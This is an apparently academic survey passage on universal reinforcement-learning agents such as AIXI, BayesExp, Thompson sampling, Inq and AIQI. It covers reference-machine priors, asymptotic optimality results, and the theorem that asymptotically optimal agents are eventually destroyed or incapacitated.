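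For prediction, this is a good answer to the worry about reference machines. If a more suitable machine is available to us, it is already in the store, and a short program can switch to it. Two people with different stores will have different priors, but the difference only reflects what each of them knows.

The theorem does not cover actions. Suppose the fixed machine is the dogmatic one above, with the four-bit prefix. The constant in the theorem is then only about 4 bits worse than with an ordinary machine. But whenever the store makes an environment easy to describe, it makes the punishing version just as easy to describe, and that version has fifteen times the weight of the plain one. An agent with this prior could look up anything on the Web and would still expect hell if it departed from $\pi$.

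The records would help more if the agent used them as evidence and not only as a shorthand. If it reads that many people have taken $\beta$ and done well, it can reject the hypothesis that $\beta$ is dangerous for everyone, but not the hypothesis that $\beta$ is dangerous only for the agent, because the records are not about the agent's own actions. Human knowledge can therefore improve a machine that was already reasonable, but it cannot make the dogmatic machine reasonable.

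### When data correct a bad prior

Defenders of universal priors often say that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this claim conflicts with another common defense, that we can approximate an uncomputable prior well enough to use it.

Suppose a predictor has seen ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the predictor predicts another zero. On a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so the predictor predicts a one. All universal priors assign probability zero to the same events, so by a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the largest difference between the probabilities any two of them give to an event almost surely shrinks to zero as they are updated on the same data. But for any fixed number of zeros, there is a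 machine on which the predictor still predicts a one next.

No program can compute a universal prior, so anyone making predictions in practice has to use a computable approximation. Neth applies an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to these approximations. For any computable predictor, there is a binary sequence in which each symbol is the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equally likely. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor. The predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

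For a predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip, this sequence consists of zeros only. Another computable predictor could be certain that every symbol will be 0. If both see zeros forever, the first will always give the next 0 a probability of 1/2, and the second will always give it a probability of 1. In the same way, two computable approximations of a universal prior may rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart, which implies that at least one of two such predictors must give a positive probability to more shared evidence driving them towards total disagreement.

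The defender then has to choose between an uncomputable prior, which converges but which nobody can use, and a computable one, for which the effects of a bad machine may never disappear. The defender could answer that the uncomputable prior is their real opinion and the computable one is only a tool for approximating it, but Neth doubts that any physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. He adds that his argument is a problem for those who want a universal prior, but not for those who see a prior as a personal opinion and don't expect reasonable people to agree.

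Agents are worse off, because a dogmatic prior can mislead them forever even without any approximation.

This also limits the method of using data to select the machine, which works well for predictors. Young shows that an average over all machines gives increasing relative weight to those that predict a dataset well, and that its total excess loss is less than $\log_2(1/h)$, where $h$ is the initial weight of the process that generated the data. If $h = 2^{-500}$, the excess is under 500 bits, or under 0.05 bits per document over 10,000 documents. But as long as a dogmatic agent follows $\pi$, its data cannot favour the ordinary machine over the dogmatic one.

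### Learning phases

A learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices counteracts the plain dogmatic prior, because a single rewarded departure from $\pi$ disproves it.

The right length for the phase is harder to determine. Suppose the prior gives weight 10/11 to an environment that starts punishing departures from $\pi$ only after step $N$, and 1/11 to the ordinary mixture. Until step $N$, the two make the same predictions whatever the agent does. If $N$ is 10,001 and the phase lasts 10,000 steps, the agent is just as dogmatic at the end of the phase as it was at the start.

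Suppose the prior spreads the 10/11 over all values of $N$, in proportion to $1/N^2$. Only about 0.006% of this weight is on values above 10,000. If the operator makes the agent depart from $\pi$ throughout the phase, and the rewards are positive, the weight of the remaining punishing environments falls from 91% to about 0.06%. A long enough phase is sufficient for any one prior of this kind, but no single length is sufficient for all of them, so the operator needs to know something about the prior to choose the length.

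Other bad priors persist however long the phase lasts. An agent might believe that blowing up the sun would bring enormous rewards, and no responsible operator would let it test that belief. An agent that can tell when the operator stops overriding it might start out believing that the punishment begins at that moment, and nothing that happens during the phase is evidence against this.

So an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced to, while forced exploration doesn't help if the prior is bad enough. A learning phase is useful for priors in between, but recognising them would require the criterion for reasonable priors that the learning phase was supposed to replace.

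Designers might instead give up on a universal prior and give the agent their own beliefs. This avoids the circularity, because they would not claim that their beliefs are the only reasonable ones. But they would have to find out what these beliefs are, and they cannot infer them from their choices alone. If we double the probability of a possible world and halve the value of everything that can happen there, all expected values stay the same. For example, someone who does not insure a house against floods may think that floods are unlikely or may not care much about the house.

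Leike and Hutter also point to remedies that change the agent rather than the prior. One adds an exploration component to AIXI, and another is the "optimism" that Sunehag and Hutter proposed in 2012. An agent with an exploration component sometimes takes actions that are suboptimal under its own prior, so adopting this remedy means giving up the claim that Bayes-optimal behaviour is enough.

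## The view that agents should be judged in the limit

Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, and rankings by Legg–Hutter score change with the reference machine. Asymptotic optimality avoids both problems. A policy is asymptotically optimal only if its value approaches the best available value in every computable environment, so the definition doesn't depend on a prior. The test is also demanding. For example, a policy that always takes the first action fails in any environment that rewards only the second action.

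Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the strong and weak versions of the standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They wanted an agent that starts with no knowledge and eventually behaves optimally, whether the task is chess, Go or mowing the lawn.

The main weakness of these definitions is that they set no deadline. An agent could act at random for its first trillion steps, then begin to learn by a method that works in the limit, and still pass. No deadline could hold in every environment, because some computable environments change their rules only after a trillion steps. Leike accordingly gives no concrete rates of convergence for general environments. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is useful. An agent that fails it will keep falling short of optimal behavior in some computable environment, however long it runs.

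Hutter had conjectured in his book on AIXI that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau refuted this in 2010.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Orseau's theorem shows that, for every universal prior, there is a computable environment in which AIXI's value is exactly 1/2 below the best available value from some step on. AIXI therefore fails both the weak standard and the strong one.

The proof, as Leike presents it, starts with an environment $\mu$ in which action $\alpha$ gives reward 1/2. Action $\beta$ starts a stretch of steps with reward 0, after which the agent can choose again. A stretch that begins at step $t$ is so long that only a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a stretch that begins at step 100 lasts 44 steps.

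Suppose AIXI took $\beta$ infinitely often in $\mu$. Each time, its true value would be at most $1/t$, where $t$ is the current step. Because AIXI learns the value of its own policy, its estimate would have to approach zero at those steps. But $\mu$ is deterministic and fits everything AIXI has seen, so the weight of $\mu$ never drops below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. "Always take $\alpha$" earns 1/2 in $\mu$, so AIXI always expects at least $w(\mu)/2$ from its best policy. If $w(\mu) = 1/50$, for example, AIXI always expects at least 0.01, so if its estimates are accurate it cannot take $\beta$ at step 1,000, where its value would be at most 0.001. AIXI therefore takes $\beta$ only finitely often.

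A second environment differs from $\mu$ only in that, after that step, $\beta$ pays 1 whenever the agent takes it. AIXI sees the same percepts as in $\mu$, so it never takes $\beta$ again and earns 1/2 forever where it could earn 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

A better reference machine does not solve this problem. The dogmatic prior misleads AIXI only on peculiar machines, while this argument requires only that $\mu$ has positive weight. A sensible machine can make AIXI explore for longer, or give little weight to the environment that changes at the wrong moment, but AIXI still fails in that environment.

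### When another try is no longer worth its cost

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. Action $\alpha$ always gives reward 0.5. In environment $\nu_i$, action $\beta$ gives reward 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onward. In $\nu_\infty$, it always gives 0. Steps are numbered from 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The prior gives weight 1/2 to $\nu_\infty$ and weight $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to $\nu_i$, which is 1/4 for $\nu_0$ and 1/12 for $\nu_1$.

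Never trying $\beta$ is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent tries it once at step 0 and stays with it if it pays. With probability 1/4 the agent is in $\nu_0$ and gets 1 forever. Otherwise it gets 0 once and 0.5 from then on, which is worth 0.45. The total is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

Suppose instead that the agent tries $\beta$ at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every $\nu_i$ with $i \leq 100$. The later ones had a total prior weight of only 1/204, so the posterior weight of $\nu_\infty$ is now 102/103. Even if the next try succeeds in all of the remaining environments, its value is at most

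$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5. Waiting does not change this calculation, because rewards from $\alpha$ carry no information about $\beta$. The agent never tries $\beta$ again.

The same calculation works for other steps. A failed try at step $t$ leaves a weight of $1/(t+3)$ on the environments where $\beta$ will still succeed, so another try is worth at most $0.45 + 0.55/(t+3)$, which is below 0.5 for $t \geq 9$. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore makes at most ten unsuccessful tries, however long it lives. If the true environment is $\nu_{1000}$, it earns 0.5 forever though 1 is available.

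Given its prior and discounting, the agent is right to stop trying after the failure at step 100, because another try would lose 0.05 with probability 102/103 and gain at most 0.5 with probability 1/103. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep making such bad bets forever. Someone who accepts the prior and the discounting has no reason to want that, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ nearly all of the weight falls on the next few dozen steps. Asymptotic optimality appeals more to a designer who cares about how the agent performs a million steps from now and does not trust the prior.

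An agent that tries $\beta$ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on finds the reward in $\nu_{1000}$ at step 1,024. If the true environment is $\nu_\infty$, each try lowers the agent's value by 0.05, but the tries become so rare that the running average of the shortfall goes to zero. The agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal in this small class. It is not strongly so, because the shortfall returns to 0.05 at every power of two. Changing the schedule doesn't make a deterministic agent strongly optimal, because it still has to try $\beta$ infinitely often in case the environment is $\nu_i$ for some large $i$, and each try lowers its value by 0.05 in $\nu_\infty$.

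### Impossibility results

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Under slow discounting, one wasted step barely lowers a policy's value, so the proof considers longer stretches. Suppose action $\alpha$ gives reward 1/2 and action $\beta$ gives reward 0. If a policy takes $\beta$ throughout a stretch that carries a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of the stretch is at most 3/8. There is therefore a step $T$ after which a strongly asymptotically optimal policy never does this.

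A second environment is the same except that, after step $T$, completing such a stretch makes $\beta$ give reward 1 from then on. The policy never completes one, so its value stays at or below 1/2, whereas "always take $\beta$" has a value of at least 3/4. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the stretch is only three steps long, and "always take $\beta$" gets reward 0 twice and then 1 forever, for a value of 0.81. The second environment is computable even if the policy is not, since its program only has to store $T$.

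Whether a weakly optimal policy exists depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter used the weights $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, under which an agent at step $t$ cares as much about the next $t$ steps as about everything after them. Suppose action $\alpha$ gives reward 1/2 and action $\beta$ gives 1/4. Choosing $\beta$ from step $t$ to step $2t$ takes up half of the agent's life so far and lowers its running average by at least 1/64, so an agent that does this infinitely often is not weakly optimal. If it eventually stops, it is not weakly optimal in another environment, where $\beta$ gives 1 once the agent has completed such a stretch. Always choosing $\beta$ there gives 1/4 for half of the weight and 1 for the rest, which totals 5/8, while the agent gets at most 1/2.

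A growing horizon helps a Bayesian agent in ergodic Markov decision processes, but not in the class of all computable environments, because there the agent needs to explore more as the horizon grows. Leike cites a later theorem by Lattimore that a weakly optimal deterministic policy exists only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, but the weights $t^{-2}$ do not.

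Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no computable policy is weakly optimal, whatever the discounting. An environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 only when the agent takes a different action from the one the program outputs. The policy then gets 0 at every step, though it could have got 1. The proof uses the same trick as Putnam's argument against computable predictors. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a small change extends the proof to policies that randomise. With two actions, for instance, the environment can reward whichever action the policy is less likely to take, so the policy gets about half of the available reward at best.

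Lattimore and Hutter did not find this result very troubling. The hostile environment is about as complex as the policy itself, and they saw little reason to expect the world to be adversarial, although they acknowledged that other learning agents could start an arms race of complexity. Smaller classes also allow computable solutions. For the full class, Leike constructed a weakly optimal agent that is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at the agent's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

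### How random exploration makes strong optimality possible

Lattimore and Hutter state in their paper's abstract that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, and Leike and Hutter listed this as impossible in 2015. But in 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved that their agent Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those with random outcomes, if its effective horizon stays bounded.

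Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different kinds of policy. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function that gives one action for each history, whereas Inq chooses some of its actions at random. Leike had already stressed in his thesis that the 2011 result holds only for deterministic policies.

A randomizing agent can be strongly optimal in the class from Cohen, Catt and Hutter's example, where no deterministic agent can be. Suppose the agent takes $\beta$ with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ until $\beta$ yields a reward. Its value at step $t$ is an average over its own future coin flips, so the reward lost by a possible try is weighted by the probability of that try. If the true environment is $\nu_\infty$, the shortfall in value is about 0.0005 at step 1,000 and goes to zero. But the sum $1/1000 + 1/1001 + \ldots$ is infinite, so the agent keeps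 trying $\beta$ forever with probability 1.

The 2011 proof doesn't work for randomising policies because it relies on the claim that a strongly optimal policy stops completing long stretches of $\beta$ after some step $T$. A randomising policy can still complete them occasionally after any step, as long as each one was unlikely beforehand.

Exploring at random with a probability that depends only on the time step is not enough in the full class, however. Suppose $\beta$ gives reward only at steps that are powers of two. From step 1,024 on, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ has less than a 1 in 500 chance of ever trying $\beta$ at such a step. Cohen and colleagues make this point about simple random exploration in general. A probability that declines more slowly has the same problem, because some environments offer even rarer opportunities. The agents that work in random environments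 explore according to what they still expect to learn.

### The agents that succeed

| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Random bursts, at random times | Weak, in deterministic environments | Constant (geometric discounting) |
| BayesExp | When it expects to learn more than a falling threshold | Weak | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
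| Thompson sampling | Whenever it samples a false environment | In mean | No condition |
| Inq | More often the more it expects to learn | Strong | Bounded |

Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$, and for the next $\log t$ steps it chooses actions by coin flip. In a million steps, it starts about 14 bursts and spends roughly 100 steps exploring. The bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a particular sequence of actions. If the agent's current model were wrong in a way that lost it reward on a fraction of steps that did not shrink to zero, infinitely many bursts would start at such steps. In one of them, the coin flips would produce the actions that expose the error.

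BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter proposed in 2014 and Leike later revised, explores on purpose. It measures learning by *information gain*, the divergence between the agent's posterior weights after an experiment and its weights before:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid \text{after})\,\log\frac{w(\nu \mid \text{after})}{w(\nu \mid \text{before})}$$

An agent with the dogmatic belief from earlier gives weight 10/11 to an environment where $\beta$ leads to hell and 1/11 to one where $\beta$ gives reward 1 forever. Trying $\beta$ once reveals which environment is true. With natural logarithms, the information gain is 0.095 if $\beta$ leads to hell and 2.4 if it gives reward 1 forever, so the expected gain is 0.30.

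At each decision, BayesExp computes the highest information gain it can expect over an effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. The agent's total expected information gain over its lifetime cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, which measures its initial uncertainty, and this limits the time it spends exploring. If the entropy is 100 and the threshold is still 0.01 after a billion steps, the agent expects at most 10,000 exploration phases in that time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each phase lasts 459 steps, so exploration takes less than 0.5% of the billion steps. In the true environment $\mu$, the bound can be larger by a factor of up to $1/w(\mu)$. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, exploration could take up a fixed share of its lifetime.

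Thompson sampling is a method from the 1930s for choosing between treatments or slot machines. The agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights, acts optimally for that environment over an effective horizon, and then draws again. With the dogmatic belief above, about one draw in eleven is the environment where $\beta$ gives reward 1, and the agent then takes $\beta$. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment.

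Leike explains the result by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. The first group has optimal policies that also do well in the true environment. With the second, the agent expects more reward than the true environment can give, so these environments lose weight when it follows their optimal policies and gets less. With the third, the agent expects too little reward, and following their optimal policies may teach it nothing. But the agent also keeps drawing environments from the first group, and the higher rewards it then receives are evidence against the third. The actual proof uses a different, statistical argument, because in a random environment a low reward may just be bad luck.

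Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike's theorem is about convergence in mean, and neither property implies the other. The agent that tries $\beta$ at every power of two is weakly optimal, but its expected shortfall is 0.05 at each of those steps. Conversely, if an agent wastes all the steps from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}$ with probability $1/n$, independently for each $n$, its expected shortfall goes to zero. But it wastes infinitely many of these blocks, and each makes up half of the agent's steps by the time the block ends, so its average shortfall does not converge to zero.

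Inq explores by *expeditions*. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for $m$ steps that has the highest expected information gain. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those it could have started a few steps earlier, and takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\Big\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, Inq acts as AIXI would. Under the dogmatic belief above, with $\eta = 1$, the one-step expedition alone gives Inq a 30% chance of taking $\beta$ at the first step.

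Inq never commits to an expedition, so to finish a three-step one it has to choose that expedition three times in a row. Each choice has a probability of at most 1/36, which makes the chance of finishing less than one in 46,000. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency to get the strong guarantee. If an agent committed to long expeditions, its value would drop each time it started one, however rarely it did so.

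The proof again relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. Cohen and colleagues choose a prior slightly steeper than $2^{-K(\nu)}$ so that its entropy is finite. The probability of each expedition then goes to zero, which means that the information expected from even the most informative plans does too. AIXI learns only the consequences of its own policy, but Inq's policy includes every informative expedition with some probability, so Inq learns the consequences of all courses of action, and its choices become as good as those of an agent that knows the environment. The condition on the horizon is needed because Inq's predictions converge for any fixed number of steps ahead, but perhaps not for a number that grows with its age. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

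All of these agents would eventually test the dogmatic belief that keeps AIXI from trying other actions, and if the belief were true, they would end up in hell.

### Tests in small grids

None of these agents is computable in the full class, but approximations can run in small worlds. Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in square grids with one dispenser, a cell that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent enters it. They followed the conventions of a 2017 comparison by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, averaging over 50 simulations with $\gamma = 0.99$. The agents planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures.

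In 10-by-10 grids, the three agents performed about equally well. In 20-by-20 grids, Inq and BayesExp again performed similarly, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the short planning horizon. When Thompson sampling draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, it sees no reward within reach and moves at random. The other two agents always have a reason to visit new cells.

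The experiment provides little evidence about the theorems, which assume perfect planning and unlimited time. It does suggest that seeking information is a practical way to explore. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, exploring a grid well only means visiting new cells, so a much simpler rule might have done just as well.

### An agent without a model of its environment

All the agents above use an explicit model of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents the first agent without such a model that is proven to be near-optimal in general environments. The agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward it will receive after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

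For each past step, AIQI adds up the discounted rewards it received over the next $H$ steps, rounds the total to one of $M$ levels, and gives the result to a Bayesian predictor. The totals for the most recent steps are not yet complete, so AIQI uses $N$ separate predictors in rotation, each of which receives only every $N$th total.

Kim and Lee proved that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, suitable settings bring AIQI's value within $\varepsilon$ of the best available value in the limit, with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, their conditions amount to acting at random at most once in 1,000 steps, using 1,000 levels, adding up rewards over 66 steps and rotating through 104 predictors. AIQI never quite reaches the strong standard, because it never stops acting at random. Its shortfall can still be made as small as one likes, whereas AIXI can stay 0.5 below the optimum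 forever. Kim and Lee apply the same proof to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own behaviour. Adding random exploration to it lets them drop the original proof's assumptions, which they consider unjustified.

The guarantee assumes that the predictors give some weight to the true distribution of AIQI's future rewards, a condition called a grain of truth. This distribution depends on AIQI's own behaviour, which in turn depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. So AIQI doesn't need a model of the environment, but it still relies on something uncomputable.

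Near-optimality in the limit also makes AIQI nearly Bayes-optimal. After enough time, its value in the mixture $\xi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible, for any prior over the class, because exploration has removed most of the uncertainty that could make the two standards conflict. Bayes-optimality does not imply near-optimality in the limit, since AIXI is Bayes-optimal but is not near-optimal in the limit.

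AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. Kim and Lee construct a task with short episodes, which have two steps in the simplest case. Taking action 1 twice earns a reward of 1, starting with 1 and then switching earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns 0.2. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of an agent that, after starting with 1, repeats it only one time in ten. In this record, starting with 1 earns 0.1 on average, so AIQI prefers to start with another action. An agent that models the environment, such as AIXI, can work out from the same record that taking 1 twice earns the full reward.

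## Why agents that are optimal in the limit end up destroyed or incapacitated

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that enters hell at its first step can do no better from then on, so it counts as asymptotically optimal in that environment.

Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out when they introduced the standard. Under both versions, an agent counts as optimal even if it deliberately heads for a "hell" state that it cannot leave. They thought the problem was probably unavoidable for any learner in a non-ergodic environment. It also affects the "probably approximately correct" algorithms for finite Markov decision processes, which provably act nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

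Leike and Hutter added that traps can even make optimality in the limit easier to achieve. For example, an environment might give high reward only for playing chess well, but also contain a locked room where nothing the agent does makes any difference. Learning to play chess well takes a long time, whereas an agent in the locked room acts optimally at once.

An asymptotically optimal agent also has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain "hidden treasure", as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) warned in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Suppose the agent BayesExp gives weight 0.999 to an environment where action $\beta$ leads to hell and 0.001 to one where it leads to heaven. Taking $\beta$ once would reveal which environment it is in, so the expected information gain is the entropy of these weights, about 0.008 nats. BayesExp takes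 $\beta$ once its falling threshold for exploration drops below 0.008, even though it is 99.9% sure that $\beta$ leads to hell.

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues turned these remarks into a theorem. Roughly, if an asymptotically optimal agent keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, it will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to.

### Contexts, events and access

To state the theorem, we need a precise notion of an opportunity. A *context* is a set of finite histories, such as all histories in which the last reward was 0. A context occurs at step $t$ if the history up to that step belongs to it, and it is *decidable* if a program can determine whether any given finite history belongs to it. An *event* is a set of infinite histories, such as those in which the agent at some point walks off a cliff.

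An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are four fixed things:

- a decidable context that occurs infinitely often,
- a computable deterministic policy,
- a number of steps $k$,
- a probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

such that following the policy for $k$ steps from the context always has a chance of more than $\varepsilon$ of making the event happen. Otherwise the event *becomes inaccessible*.

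For example, suppose action $\alpha$ gives reward 0.5, and action $\beta$, a jump from a cliff, gives reward 0 and kills the agent with probability 1%. The agent's death is then accessible in the context of all histories in which it is still alive, with the policy "take $\beta$", $k = 1$, and any $\varepsilon$ just below 0.01.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, because the theorem holds for any event. They suggest that it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. Neither works literally, since an event counts as having happened only when the history so far settles it, and no finite history guarantees either condition. Defining destruction as entering a part of the environment where rewards are always 0 avoids this problem. Another of their examples shows why a fixed definition would be awkward. If an agent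 copies itself to another machine and continues there while the original receives no more reward, one could argue that it has survived.

The theorem also makes a *No Heaven* assumption about the true environment $\mu$, which requires that, with probability 1, the agent's value in $\mu$ stays below some number less than 1 from some step on. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the value never exceeds 0.53.

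### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step is what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything lemma. For any computable deterministic policy, any number of steps $m$, and any decidable context that occurs infinitely often, with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows that policy for $m$ steps from that context infinitely often.

Suppose first that the agent takes an action $\beta$ in some context exactly $n$ times and then never again, although the context keeps occurring. Let $\nu$ be a second environment that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until the agent takes $\beta$ in this context for the $(n+1)$th time. That action and every later action yield a reward of 1.

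The environment $\nu$ is computable, since its program only has to simulate $\mu$, recognise the context and count to $n+1$. The agent never makes the $(n+1)$th try, so it sees the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and cannot tell the two environments apart. But whenever the context occurs in $\nu$, the best available value is 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's value below some number less than 1. In the cliff example, the agent's value is at most 0.5, so the shortfall is at least 0.5 each time. Since the shortfall does not go to zero, the agent is not strongly optimal in $\nu$.

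The argument also covers agents that randomise. Such an agent might always keep some chance of making another try, which would raise its value in $\nu$. But on the histories where it never tries again, this chance must fade to zero, and its value in $\nu$ becomes nearly the same as in $\mu$. So for each $n$, the probability that the agent stops after exactly $n$ tries is zero. Since there are only countably many values of $n$, the probability that it ever stops is also zero.

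The lemma extends to longer plans by induction. Suppose it holds for plans of $m-1$ steps, but the agent completes some $m$-step plan only $n$ times. It still completes the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often. Let $\nu$ give reward 1 forever once the agent completes the whole plan for the $(n+1)$th time. Then in $\nu$ the agent is infinitely often one action away from this permanent reward but never takes that action, so it again fails to be strongly optimal.

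The proof uses only copies of the true environment with a prize attached, so restricting the class of environments helps only if it removes these copies. The copies become more far-fetched as the prize requires more attempts. An environment in which the millionth jump succeeds takes perhaps 30 more bits to describe than one in which no jump does, so a universal prior gives it about a billionth as much weight. Unlike a Bayesian agent, a strongly optimal agent cannot disregard such an environment.

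### From trying everything to destruction

By Theorem 1, if $\mu$ satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

If the event stays accessible, the definition supplies a context, a policy, a number of steps and a probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent follows this policy from this context infinitely often, and each time the event has a chance of more than $\varepsilon$. The probability that it has not happened after $N$ tries is at most

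$$(1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

which goes to zero. An agent that runs a 1% risk of death 100 times survives with probability 37%. After 500 times the probability is about 0.7%, and after 1,000 times it is about 0.004%.

The lemma also implies that a strongly optimal agent cannot begin dangerous plans, break off whenever it sees a warning, and so complete only the safe ones. If a plan stays dangerous, the warnings keep coming, so "a warning has just appeared" is itself a context that occurs infinitely often, and the agent must sometimes continue after the warning.

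The theorem gives no timescale, however. Suppose the agent in the cliff example jumps with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It then survives the first $T$ steps with probability about $T^{-0.01}$, which is 81% for a billion steps. This probability falls to one half only after about $10^{30}$ steps.

An agent is likely to die much sooner in a world with many dangers. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, each with a 1% risk of death, and the agent takes each with probability $1/t$. At step 10,000 it has a 10% chance of taking one of them, and its risk of death per step is $10/t$, or 0.1%. Its chance of surviving from there to step 20,000 is about $(1/2)^{10}$, or 0.1%. How soon an asymptotically optimal agent dies therefore depends on how many dangers there are and how fast its exploration slows down, and the theorem doesn't specify either.

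An agent that never reduces its exploration does even worse. Kim and Lee's AIQI, with the settings given earlier, acts at random at most once in 1,000 steps. At that maximum rate, an agent with two actions takes each one at random about 500 times in a million steps. If one of them carries a 1% risk of death each time, AIQI has about a 0.7% chance of surviving those 500 random choices. This follows from its random actions alone and does not depend on the theorem.

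### The version for weak optimality

A weakly optimal agent can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace "infinitely often" with "regularly", which means on a share of steps that does not shrink to zero. For example, a context that occurs every tenth step is regular. Their Theorem 2 shows that, with probability 1, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. If an agent comes to the cliff edge only at steps that are powers of two, its visits are not regular, so the theorem does not imply that it will ever jump.

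The proof in the paper's appendix covers dangers that a single action can trigger. If the agent took $\beta$ from a regular context only $n$ times, it would be one action from heaven in $\nu$ on a fixed share of steps, so its average shortfall could not go to zero.

The proof has a gap for longer plans. A weakly optimal agent may begin a two-step plan infinitely often but so rarely that the share of steps on which it is one action from heaven shrinks to zero. The proof shows that these steps do not occur regularly, but it does not follow that they occur only finitely often, as the proof assumes.

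The claim itself is false if discounting is steep. Let $\alpha$ give a reward of 0.5 and $\beta$ a reward of 0, and let $\gamma = 0.3$. Consider an agent that takes $\beta$ with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, but never twice in a row, and that switches to a known weakly optimal policy as soon as a reward differs from these values.

The current step carries 0.7 of the weight, so $\beta$ can be better than $\alpha$ only if it gives an immediate reward above about 0.29 or the agent has just taken $\beta$. If $\beta$ gave that much on a fixed share of steps, the agent would eventually discover this from its single tries. A reward for taking $\beta$ twice in a row is worth at most 0.3 to an agent that has not started, which is less than the 0.5 from $\alpha$. It would be worth pursuing only just after the agent has taken $\beta$, which happens more and more rarely. The agent is therefore weakly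 optimal. It could take $\beta$ twice in a row at any step but never does, so it would survive if doing so were fatal.

If the agent is more patient, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a prize at the end of a seven-step plan is worth at least $0.9^6$, or 0.53, when the agent begins. An agent that earns 0.5 and keeps passing up this plan falls short on a fixed share of steps, so it is not weakly optimal. For an agent that earns 0.5, the theorem therefore holds for dangers that take up to seven steps, and for longer ones if $\gamma$ is closer to 1.

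### How much "incapacitated" covers

An agent can satisfy the theorem without being destroyed if its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They admit that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot that could no longer cause its own destruction would have lost a great deal. Even a pen gives a psychiatric patient the means of self-destruction.

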